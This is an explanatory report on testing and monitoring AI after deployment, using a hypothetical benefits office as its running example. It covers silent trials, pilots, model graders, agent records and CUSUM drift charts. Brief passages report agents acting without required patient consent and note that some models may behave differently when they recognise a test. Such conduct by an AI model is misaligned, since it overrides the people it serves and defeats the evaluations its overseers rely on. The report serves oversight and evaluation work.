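The researchers found the fault through a silent test, in which the system processes live cases but nobody acts on its outputs. Some hospitals now require this step. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes PACS-AI, which runs AI models on medical images and is installed at six Canadian hospitals. A model must pass a silent test before PACS-AI shows the model's results to clinicians.

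The PACS-AI team does two simpler checks first. It audits each model's files, and has found missing components and a fact sheet that listed the wrong type of scan. It also sends each hospital ten benchmark exams with the model, to confirm that the model gives the same predictions there as it did for the developers. The team added this second check after finding that different versions of a common software library processed images differently and changed the results. A deployer could ask any supplier for a similar set of cases with known outputs.

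Live data also shows how often a system cannot produce an answer. Over about six weeks in 2026, three models already in use at the Montreal Heart Institute completed 515 of 607 jobs. The other 92 failed because the exam contained no images of the type the model needed. Silent running would have revealed this problem, which an offline test on suitable images would have missed. If the benefits office's AI could not process the same share of claims, staff would have to sort about 1,500 a month by hand.

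If nobody sees a system's outputs during testing, they can't influence the outcomes used to score it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, clinicians at the four sites were already receiving the model's alerts. An alert might lead a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert could help produce the outcome that counted it as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by storing the scores and hiding them from clinicians.

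In a silent trial, someone still has to establish the right answers to compare with the system's outputs. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies, few of which checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that methods varied widely and clear guidance was lacking. A deployer therefore shouldn't accept a silent trial as evidence without asking how many outputs someone checked.

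The benefits office would also have to pay for the AI while staff continued to sort every claim. And the office still wouldn't know what caseworkers do when they see the AI's answers.

### Pilots

In a limited pilot, some staff use the AI for real work, so the office can now see whether they correct its mistakes, ignore it or accept everything. The AI's effect can depend heavily on who uses it. Kadoury and colleagues report that one heart-imaging model raised cardiologists' accuracy from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%. A pilot with the benefits office's best caseworkers may therefore poorly predict how trainees will do.

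Users' opinions alone are not enough to test an AI system. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 78% of 638 clinician ratings were positive, but the ratings covered only 15% of the reports. Clinicians were also more likely to review cases that the AI had flagged or where they disagreed with it. Kadoury and colleagues warn that such ratings are not unbiased estimates of accuracy. The benefits office should check a random sample of the pilot claims, including those that nobody complained about.

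Mistakes in a pilot affect real people, even where the law exempts pilots from the usual requirements. The office should therefore set an end date and decide in advance what result would stop the pilot early.

Some pilots end in refusal. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine dropped an AI tool for its cancer registry, the database in which a hospital records its cancer cases, after accuracy peaked at about 80%. The hospital system was willing to use AI elsewhere, and had deployed more than 25 tools of its own (Gamble, *Inside Job*). If one registry entry in five is wrong and staff can't tell which, they have to check them all, and the tool may save little work. The same accuracy might be acceptable in a tool that only suggests which files to read first.

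According to Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, the North Carolina institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its sites after a pilot in which the agent cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures workload, so a pass mark for safety would need a different measure, such as how many urgent calls reached a nurse late.

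### Testing a system without access to the model

A deployer can run all of these tests without inspecting the model, either by querying the system or by testing through the supplier. The Office of Management and Budget suggests both methods to agencies.

If the benefits office queries the system itself, it should use the same version, settings and instructions that caseworkers will use. It should also submit some claims more than once. *Evaluate*, the testing part of Australia's technical standard, points out that an AI system may give different outputs for the same input. If the system changes its answer on 4% of repeated claims, two people with identical circumstances could be treated differently even if the average error rate is acceptable. The office should also ask whether the system learns while in use, because a system that does could change without a formal update. Querying can show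 which claims the system gets wrong, but staff will often have to guess why.

If the supplier runs the test, the office should send the claims without the answers and score the outputs itself. The supplier could still use a better version than the one it sells, or have its staff correct the outputs. The office can check for this by rerunning a sample of the claims on the installed product.

With either method, the supplier may have trained its model on the test cases, so the model may have memorised the answers or learned patterns that work only on those cases. The Office of Management and Budget warns that this can make a system look accurate in tests but perform worse in real use. It can happen unintentionally, for example if a supplier adapting its product to the benefits office's old claims receives the test claims in the same batch.

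The safest test claims are ones that did not exist when the supplier trained the model. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues trained the sepsis model on patients from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. The benefits office could also withhold some claims from the supplier and compare the model's error rate on them with its rate on claims the supplier had seen. An error rate of 3% on the claims the supplier had seen and 7% on the new ones would be suspicious, although the new claims might be harder. If the supplier hosts the system, even ordinary queries send the supplier the test claims, so the office needs a contract term that forbids training on them. It also needs fresh claims for the next test.

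### Recording the baseline and the conditions

The test results become the baseline only if someone records enough detail to repeat the test. PACS-AI shows a model's results to clinicians only if the model has a fact sheet listing its intended use, suitable patients, performance overall and by subgroup, known failures and last validation date.

The benefits office needs a similar record. It should include the number of claims tested as well as the error rate, because 100 errors in 2,000 claims give a much firmer baseline than 25 in 500, although both rates are 5%. It should also give the AI's version and settings, the results for each kind of error and each group, how the office chose the claims and decided the right answers, and how staff did on the same claims.

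The director can then set conditions that match the evidence. If the test included only 12 claims from seasonal workers, the director could approve the AI for other claimants and have staff sort seasonal workers' claims by hand until the office has tested the AI on more of them.

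## What is measured once a system is in use

Once the benefits office's AI is in use, nobody knows the right answer for most of the claims it sorts. The office has to use samples, what later happens to claimants, and indirect signs such as complaints and error messages to estimate how well the AI is working.

### Six kinds of monitoring

NIST AI 800-4, which Rao and colleagues wrote for the US standards institute in March 2026, is the broadest survey of the subject. It draws on 87 papers and on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. It lists what practitioners find difficult, but it is not a standard and doesn't test which kinds of monitoring work.

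Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The table applies them to the benefits office.

| Category | Example of a measure | Source of the data | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of claims sorted incorrectly | A sample that caseworkers decide again | The law changes, but the AI sorts claims as before |
| Operations | Share of claims the AI fails to process | Error logs | A scanner fault drops the last page of each form |
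| Human factors | Share of the AI's choices that caseworkers overrule | Case-management software, observation of staff | Busy caseworkers accept every answer |
| Security | Number of suspicious inputs and logins | Access logs, checks on inputs and outputs | Claimants learn which phrases lead to quick payment |
| Compliance | Share of claimants who receive a legally required notice | Case files | Notices stop after a software update |
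| Large-scale impacts | Waiting times and errors for each group of claimants | Claims and appeals, compared with population data | Seasonal workers stop applying |

A system can do well in one category and badly in another. For example, if the scanner drops a page, the AI may run without an error message but sort the claim incorrectly. Human factors made up a larger share of what workshop participants raised than of what the papers covered. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

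Australia's technical standard covers similar topics in Criteria 128 to 139. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies that adopt the standard to test the system periodically, check for drift, and monitor the system's infrastructure, safety, reliability, security and costs. Operators must understand when, why and how to intervene.

Staff surveys are cheap, but the agency points out that interviewing people and watching them use the system may reveal more. To find unintended consequences, it suggests tracing how staff use the AI's outputs, offering several ways to complain or contest a result, and checking whether some demographic groups are missing from the data. A benefits office that studied only the claims it received would miss people who had given up applying. Criterion 139 tells agencies to monitor compliance but gives no examples.

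### Checked samples

The most direct way to measure errors is to have experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of recent claims again, as in a periodic test. The office can then compare the sample's error rate with its 5% baseline, after allowing for chance variation.

A sample misleads if it is drawn from only one group of claims. Suppose the AI's 500 monthly errors consist of 100 wrong payments among the 6,000 claims it sends to quick payment, and 400 needless delays among the 4,000 it sends to caseworkers. The office might check only the caseworkers' files because someone has already opened them, but it would then find an error rate of 10% and miss all 100 wrong payments.

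It could instead check the same number of claims from each group, but then it must weight the results. The error rates are about 1.7% for quick payments and 10% for caseworkers' files. A simple average would be 5.8%, but weighting the two rates by 60% and 40% gives the correct 5%.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a British draft, describes a simple audit of an AI tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Staff review every X-ray the AI flagged and calculate how often it was right. This measures false alarms but not the collapsed lungs the AI missed. A fuller audit compares the AI's findings with radiologists' reports and examines the disagreements. It can still miss cases that both the AI and the radiologist got wrong, so staff also need to check some of the cases where the two agree.

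### Later outcomes

Sometimes the right answer becomes known later without anyone having to decide the case again. For example, a patient does or doesn't develop sepsis, or a review of a benefit claim uncovers an overpayment. These outcomes are valuable because they don't depend on an expert's opinion of a file.

However, the results may arrive too late. If the office discovers wrong decisions only after six months, an increase in the error rate from 5% to 7% will have caused 1,200 extra errors and cost $240,000 before the first results come in. The office also learns only about the claims it reviews, so if it reviews mostly large payments, it will know little about errors in small ones.

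As with the sepsis alerts, using the AI may change the outcome. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) examines a system in Bern that warns intensive-care staff of circulatory failure. Clinicians ordered a particular blood test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the clinicians may have noticed the patient's decline themselves. Either way, the hospital has more complete data on the patients the AI flagged.

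### When staff overrule the AI

The override rate, the share of the AI's answers that staff overrule, is easy to collect and available immediately. A change in the rate is hard to interpret because it depends on both the AI's errors and the staff's attention.

Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office see every choice the AI makes. They catch 400 of its 500 errors a month and never overrule a correct answer, which gives an override rate of 4%. A year later the rate has fallen to 2%, or 200 claims a month. There are at least two explanations:

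- The AI has improved and makes only 250 errors. Caseworkers still catch 80% of them, and 50 reach claimants.
- The AI still makes 500 errors, but caseworkers now catch only 40% of them, and 300 reach claimants.

The override rate is identical in both cases. The office needs a checked sample to find out which explanation is right. The time caseworkers spend on each file is another clue, and *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, lists the time staff take to process an AI's output among the signals to watch. If that time fell from four minutes to 20 seconds, the office should worry, although experienced staff may just have become faster.

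An override does not prove that the AI was wrong. In a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues studied a system that uses a wearable sensor to predict when tetanus will get worse. For one patient, a clinician dismissed or doubted five alerts that came less than six hours before the patient reached the most severe stage. Across all 15 patients, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about those who were already severely ill. They may have been tired of alerts, or they may have learned nothing new from them.

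### Complaints, appeals and incident reports

Complaints and appeals can reveal problems that the office didn't think to measure, but the people who complain are not a random sample. A claimant whose payment is late has a reason to call, while one who has been paid too much may not know or may prefer not to say. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) cites evidence that Americans in households with incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a refusal of health coverage. If poorer claimants behave similarly, a low number of appeals could hide errors in the claims of the people those errors would hurt most.

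Asking everyone for feedback doesn't remove the bias. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* concludes that complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI in health.

An incident report depends on someone noticing a problem and knowing where to report it. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital where an AI tool moved abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologists' list. Staff didn't know that the tool was not designed for children. A radiographer scanned a child with bleeding in the brain, saw the abnormality and assumed the AI would flag it. The scan waited several hours until a radiologist came across it. The hospital kept using the tool for adults and now puts every child's head scan at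 the top of the list.

Counts of incidents are also poor evidence of how often a system fails. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, examine the crash reports that American regulators collect on automated driving. Several reports can describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they can learn about crashes. The reports don't include the distance driven, so they can't show whether a company has more crashes because its cars are less safe or because it has more of them on the road. Lin and colleagues add that knowing the distance would not be enough to compare companies fairly if one drives in easier conditions.

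The benefits office should therefore record incidents per 1,000 claims and note any change in how staff report them. If it trains caseworkers to report near misses and reports double the next month, the AI may be no worse than before.

### What a usable record contains

Technical logs record events automatically, so they don't depend on people remembering or taking the trouble to report them. An ordinary error log records when the system stopped working or took too long, but usually not whether its answers were right or which version of the model produced them.

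Noori and colleagues designed a fuller record called MedLog, which creates an entry each time someone or something uses a medical AI model. An entry has nine fields:

- an identifier and the time
- the model and its version
- the person or program that called it
- the patient or case concerned
- the inputs
- intermediate material, such as documents the model retrieved (optional)
- the output that people saw
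- the later outcome, where available
- feedback from users

The system creates the entry when the model starts running, so a record exists even if the model then fails. Staff or software can add the outcome months later. A benefits office could use almost the same fields, with the claim in place of the patient.

The trial in Bern shows why the model's inputs and the outcome should be recorded together. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last blood test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that clinicians were worried. Clinicians at the bedside could therefore mistake a falling score for improvement when it had fallen because the data were old.

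The model's developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it small, but they had left out the moments when important measurements were missing, which is when the effect mattered most. The Bern records also confirmed a staff complaint about alarms just after admission. The first hour produced 16.5% of all alarms, and the hospital stopped sending those to physicians.

At Mount Sinai in New York, researchers logged 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would not come, but 58.5% did not come. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the error barely affected the overall figures. The hospital could find it because it could group the records by time of day and compare the predictions with what happened.

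MedLog's four trials show that a hospital can find faults in a model without access to its internal workings. The trials were short or limited to particular hospitals, and they don't show that logging improved patients' health.

### Grading answers that have no single right version

A claim is either in the right queue or not, but generative AI is harder to measure because many different answers may be acceptable. Suppose the benefits office also approves the use of a language model to draft letters that explain decisions to claimants. Two good letters may have few sentences in common, so staff can't check a draft against a single correct text.

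The office can instead write a rubric, a list of what a good letter must do. The letter might have to state the correct amount, give the real reason for the decision and explain how to appeal. Experienced staff grade a random sample of letters against this list. Grading by staff is slow and expensive, so organisations increasingly use another language model to grade the letters, a method often called "LLM-as-a-judge".

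The office needs to test the grader before relying on it. It can do this in four steps:

1. Two people grade the same letters separately, without seeing the model's grades.
2. The grader grades those letters using the same rubric.
3. The office compares the grader's agreement with each person to the two people's agreement with each other.
4. Staff examine the letters on which the grades differ, especially any serious error that the grader missed.

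Simple percentage agreement can overstate how good a grader is. If 90% of letters are acceptable, a grader that passes every letter will agree with a perfect human grader 90% of the time and catch no bad letters. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and is calculated as (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

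*EUDAIMONIA*, a 2026 test of undesirable behaviour in AI, compared its model grader with human graders. Six people each graded 30 responses from AI models, so that two people graded each of 90 responses. On this rubric, the model grader agreed with people nearly as often (86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71) as people agreed with each other (88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76).

How often model graders agree with experts varies widely by task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 that were comparable on simple agreement, model graders agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. Graders tended to do better on narrow factual questions than on open-ended ones, such as the quality of mental-health counselling. One grader had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts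 but only 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. The office should therefore include some letters with subtle errors in its check.

The choice of human graders also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's grades for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43–0.61 with three experts and 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random carelessness doesn't explain the gap. Caseworkers are the right people to judge whether a letter states the law correctly, but claimants may be better judges of whether it is clear.

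Combining several people's grades into one can hide their disagreements. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that this often makes model graders appear to match or surpass people. Li and colleagues cite a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

Model graders also have known biases. They may favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, the first of two answers, or text from related models. The office can hide which model wrote a letter, change the order of letters and use a grader from a different supplier. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a grader can give the same grade every time and still disagree with people.

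Even a fairly good grader can distort the measured error rate. Suppose it catches 80% of bad letters and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If 5% of letters are bad, it will fail 8.75% of all letters (0.8 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%), and more than half of those will be fine. If the true rate rises to 7%, the measured rate will rise to 10.25%. The office would see an increase of 1.5 percentage points when the real increase was 2.

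The office can correct for this if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. It subtracts the 5% false-alarm rate from the grader's figure of 10.25% and divides the result by 0.75, which is 0.80 minus 0.05, to get back to 7%. But the grader is also a model that its supplier may change, so the office should keep the grader's version fixed if possible and have people regularly regrade a small random sample. Otherwise it could mistake a change in the grader for a change in the letters.

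### Why an agent's whole record matters

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. At the benefits office, an agent might find that a claim lacks proof of earnings, contact the employer, update the file and tell the claimant that the claim is complete. The final message could be the same whether or not the agent had the claimant's permission to contact the employer.

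Vasudevan and colleagues tested 14 models as agents that help patients obtain care, in 47 simulated cases based on real ones. Agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). The most common fault was acting without a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%. An office that checked only outcomes would greatly overestimate how often such an agent did the job properly.

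A grader that sees only an agent's final reply can't detect faults that leave that reply unchanged. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and inserted known faults into correct records. In one kind of fault, the agent paid a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, a model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty records. It flagged the matching correct records just as often, so it did no better than guessing.

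When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole record and told it to check each step, the model flagged all of those faults and none of 100 correct records. It was much worse at checking the reply to the customer, and missed most promises that had no basis in the record. A smaller model flagged every correct record as faulty. The benefits office could run the same kind of test by copying some good records, adding one known fault to each copy and checking whether its grader can tell the copies from the originals. Faults that staff invent may differ from those an agent makes, so people should still read some ordinary records.

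The record has to contain enough for a grader to judge each step. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) notes that agent logs typically list which tools the agent used and with what settings, but not whether it followed policy or told the user the truth. The office would need to keep the rules in force at the time, the data the agent received and every message it sent. Simple software can check compliance with some of the rules, such as getting consent before contacting an employer.

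Since some models may behave differently when they recognise a test, the office should examine records of ordinary work as well as test cases.

### What makes monitoring difficult

Participants in the NIST workshops complained that there were no agreed standards for what to measure or how. The choice of measure can determine the conclusion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recalls the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the rate at which the software wrongly labelled people as high-risk differed by race. The developer replied that its risk scores were calibrated across racial groups. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness. The benefits office can avoid some of this trouble by keeping the measures it chose before approval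 and explaining any later change.

Another obstacle is that deployers have little information about the products they buy, including any faults that other customers have reported. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests asking suppliers how they check for declining performance, whether they retest after updates, and whether they collect incident reports from all their customers and share them. If one company supplies the platform and another the model, the deployer should also find out which will produce the monitoring data. These steps don't cover staff who use AI through personal accounts, because the organisation has no records of that use.

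Good logs create a privacy problem because they contain sensitive details about claims and medical cases. MedLog can store a reference to a patient's data instead of a second copy. The Digital Transformation Agency wants agencies to limit human review to authorised people, prevent suppliers from using agency data to improve their products, and make sure an authorised user can delete the data completely. The benefits office has to allow for appeals when it deletes data, since it can't investigate a decision after erasing the inputs.

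Monitoring also costs money. If two caseworkers each spend 20 minutes on each of 200 sampled claims, the checks take about 133 hours a month, close to one full-time job. In Scientific American, Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care asks whether medical AI is viable if it increases the cost of care by 20%. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping detailed records during pilots and after major updates, and afterwards only for a sample or for risky cases. This saves storage, but reviewers can't calculate an overall error rate from risky cases alone.

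Rao and colleagues leave open how often to monitor, and one workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once someone found an anomaly. Stanford Health Care tries to settle both questions in advance with monitoring plans that specify when to review each measure, who must act if it changes and what that person should do (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*).

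For the benefits office, such a plan might cover a sudden rise in quick payments from 60% to 75% of claims. The operations manager would have one working day to find out whether the supplier had changed the model and to have caseworkers check 100 of the new quick payments. If the manager couldn't explain the increase by then, staff would sort new claims by hand until the director saw the results.

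## Telling a real decline from chance

The benefits office approved its AI at an error rate of 5% and later measured 7%. How strongly this suggests a real decline depends on how many claims staff checked. If they checked 200, they found 14 errors instead of the expected ten, and an unchanged AI would make 14 or more errors about 13% of the time. If they checked 1,000, they found 70 errors instead of 50, and an unchanged AI would make 70 or more less than 1% of the time.

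### How many claims a retest needs

A retest can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or it can miss a real decline. Before testing, the office decides how much of each risk to accept and how large a rise it wants to catch. Suppose it wants to know if the error rate has doubled to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. It also wants an 80% chance of catching the rise if it has happened, which statisticians call the power of the test. The number of claims it needs is roughly

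*n* = [(*a* × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

- *p*₀ is the baseline error rate, 0.05.
- *p*₁ is the error rate the office wants to catch, 0.10.
- *a* is 1.645 and sets the false alarm rate. Chance pushes a normally distributed result more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 5% of the time. The test is one-sided, because the office is looking only for a rise.
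- *b* is 0.842 and sets the power. A normally distributed result lands higher than 0.842 standard deviations below its average 80% of the time.

The square roots measure how much chance affects the result at each error rate. With these numbers, the part in square brackets is about 12.2 and its square is about 149, so the office needs about 150 claims. This calculation allows for the errors the director has already accepted, unlike the zero-error calculation used before approval.

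Errors come in whole numbers, so the office can't meet both targets exactly. If it raises an alarm at 13 or more errors in 150 claims, the false alarm rate is 3.8% and the power is 75%. If it lowers the threshold to 12, the false alarm rate rises to 7.4% and the power to 83%.

Detecting a smaller rise takes a much larger test. The office must check about 820 claims to catch a rise to 7%, and about 3,100 to catch a rise to 6%. If two caseworkers spend 20 minutes each on every claim, 820 claims take nearly 550 hours of caseworker time. That is a lot of work, but a rise to 7% costs the office $40,000 a month.

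The formula also treats the 5% baseline as exact. If the office found 25 errors in 500 claims before approval, the true rate could plausibly have been from 3% to 7%, and a later result of 7% might reflect no change. To detect a doubling of the error rate by comparing two tests of equal size, the office would need about 340 claims in each.

### Small groups

A random sample of 150 claims includes only about 15 from a group that makes a tenth of all claims. To get 150 from that group, the office would have to draw about 1,500 claims at random. For seasonal workers, who make one claim in 500, it would have to draw about 75,000. It takes much less work to pick 150 at random from the group itself and keep them separate, as in the test before approval.

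A test on too few claims can give false reassurance. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a method for finding unequal error rates between groups of patients, using synthetic data where the true differences were known. Every subgroup in their main test was smaller than their power calculation required. They point out that "no significant difference" can mean either that the groups are equal or that the test was too small to detect a difference, and they suggest printing the smallest difference the test could detect beside each result.

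If the benefits office checks 200 claims a month, the error rate must reach a little over 9% before the office has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A monthly report of "no significant change" should include that threshold.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A 5% false alarm rate applies to every test, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. If the AI never changes and the office runs 12 independent monthly tests, that chance is 46% over the year (1 − 0.95^12). If the office instead tests five groups separately each month, it runs 60 tests and the chance rises to about 95%.

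One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each monthly test then has a false alarm rate of about 0.4%, which keeps the chance of at least one false alarm during the year below 5%. But to keep the same power, the office has to check about 274 claims a month instead of 150.

The office could instead check a new sample after each alarm. An unchanged AI would fail both tests only 0.25% of the time. But an AI whose error rate had doubled would fail both only 64% of the time, so the office would miss more real declines.

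Some monitoring systems use a fixed limit and ignore chance. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes an experimental system that retrains a medical-imaging model if any of its performance measures falls by more than 5%. The system flagged eight of 18 models. Six of the eight came from datasets that the researchers had split at random, so the passage of time could not have caused their declines.

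One of the six, a brain-scan model, had fallen from 96.5% to 96.1% accuracy, but some of its scores for individual tumour types had dropped by just over 5%. With so many measures, at least one was likely to cross the limit by chance. A lung-scan model, however, fell from 91.5% to 60%, which is far too large a drop to be sampling error and suggests some other fault.

### A running chart of errors

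Judging each monthly test separately wastes information. If the office finds 11 errors in 150 claims three months in a row, no single result triggers the alarm, but the three together are suspicious. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines the results as they arrive. Factories have used such charts since the 1950s.

The chart follows a single number, which starts at zero. Staff grade a random sample of claims in the order they arrived and update the number after each one:

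1. If the AI made an error, add 0.693.
2. If the AI was correct, subtract 0.054.
3. If the result is below zero, set it to zero.
4. If the number reaches the alarm level, investigate.

The amounts come from comparing two possible error rates, 5% and 10%. An error is twice as likely at 10%, so it adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. A correct answer is slightly less likely at 10% (0.90 against 0.95), so it adds the logarithm of 0.90/0.95, or −0.054. If the number is well above zero, 20 claims with one error lower it by 0.33, while 20 claims with three errors raise it by 1.16. Without the floor at zero, a good year could push the number far enough below zero to hide a later decline.

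The office sets the alarm level based on how often it can tolerate a false alarm. At a level of 3.5, an AI with an unchanged 5% error rate sets off the alarm about once every 2,300 claims on average, or about once a year if staff grade 200 claims a month. If the error rate doubles, the alarm goes off after about 135 claims on average, which is less than a month of grading. Raising the level to 4.5 reduces false alarms to about one every 6,500 claims, but the office then needs about 180 claims to detect the doubling.

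This chart is slower to catch a smaller rise. At a 7% error rate, the number tends to fall very slightly. It reaches the alarm level only when errors happen to cluster, which occurs after a little over 400 claims on average. An office that cares most about a rise to 7% can design the chart to detect that rise by adding 0.336 for each error and subtracting 0.021 for each correct answer.

*AIM-CU*, a software tool for monitoring clinical AI, calculates alarm levels from an acceptable false alarm rate, so staff don't have to work them out by hand. It also estimates how long detecting a decline will take.

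Simulation can also set the alarm level, even when some cases are riskier than others. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, designed a chart for AI that predicts probabilities. At each step, they simulate thousands of sets of outcomes as if the predictions were accurate, and set the alarm level so that only a small, fixed share of the simulated charts would exceed it. The method needs only the predictions and outcomes, so a deployer can use it on a product it can't inspect.

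### How well the charts work in experiments

Franck and colleagues tested their chart on simulated data with a false alarm chance of one in 200 at each step. While the predictions were accurate, false alarms came every 205 to 234 steps on average. After the researchers made the predictions inaccurate, the alarm took 14 to 43 steps on average, depending on the kind of inaccuracy and the number of cases per step.

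Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, from the FDA and several universities, tried a similar chart on mammograms in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*. They tracked the share of cancer-free patients whom an AI model correctly cleared. They fed it 100 exams a day for 60 days, then passed the images through a noise-reducing filter for another 60, as a clinic might after a software change. The share rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different exams. They also simulated a drop in a performance score from 0.86 to 0.83, a change that was smaller relative to the daily noise.

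The chart uses daily averages. It ignores a small deviation each day, called the allowance, and adds up anything beyond it. The table gives both settings in standard deviations of the daily average.

| Change | Alarm level | Daily allowance | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 83.7% to 87.6% | 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| Mammograms, 83.7% to 87.6% | 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
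| Mammograms, 83.7% to 87.6% | 4 | 1 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| Simulated score, 0.86 to 0.83 | 4 | 0.6 | 26.5 days | 404 days |
| Simulated score, 0.86 to 0.83 | 5 | 0.6 | 37.2 days | 1,251 days |
| Simulated score, 0.86 to 0.83 | 4 | 1 | 184 days | 8,197 days |

A cautious setting delayed detection of the smaller change by months. The long intervals between false alarms on the mammograms are also less certain than they look, because the researchers extrapolated them from runs with only 60 stable days each.

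The chart needs a stable period at the start to establish the normal average and its variation. If the AI's performance is already declining during that period, the office will treat the decline as normal.

An alarm level that suits one organisation may not suit another. Roy and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to track the gap in error rates between two insurance groups in 48 synthetic datasets, covering 16 diseases in each of three simulated populations. At their middle setting, the chart detected 40 of 48 changes, with an average delay of about 3,000 patients, and gave 27 false alarms. All 27 came from one population, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A benefits office that copied its supplier's alarm level could therefore get frequent false alarms or miss real changes.

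### Changes in the incoming claims

Grading claims takes time, so many organisations also look for drift in the inputs, which they can measure immediately. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use in credit scoring. The office sorts claims into categories and compares each category's current share with its share at approval. For each category it calculates

(current share − original share) × ln(current share ÷ original share)

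and adds up the results. Suppose that at approval 50% of claims were routine renewals, 30% were new claims from employees and 20% were new claims from self-employed people. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Category | Original share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Employees | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Self-employed people | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

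A common rule treats a PSI above 0.2 as a warning, so 0.063 would not trigger one. But the index doesn't measure harm, and the same PSI of 0.063 can accompany an unchanged error rate or a higher one. If the AI gets 5% of claims wrong in every category, the overall error rate stays at 5% however much the shares change. If it gets 2% of renewals, 5% of employees' claims and 12.5% of self-employed people's claims wrong, the change in shares raises the overall rate from 5% at approval to just over 6% now.

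Harm can also occur without input drift. If the law or the supplier's model changes but the same kinds of people keep applying, the PSI stays at zero even if the AI makes far more errors.

The usual PSI limit is the same for every sample size. If the office compares 50 claims, sorted into ten categories, with a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. With 10,000 claims and three categories, chance produces about 0.0002, so a PSI of 0.063 would be a real change even though it is below the limit.

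In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) found that the population stability index (PSI) can raise many false alarms when samples are small. Singh used records from a standard dataset on adults' incomes to simulate 30 days of monitoring with no drift, so every alarm was false. With an alarm limit of 0.2, PSI gave false alarms on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on an average of 12.2 days at 150 records and on 1.6 days at 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions and allows for sample size, gave false alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days.

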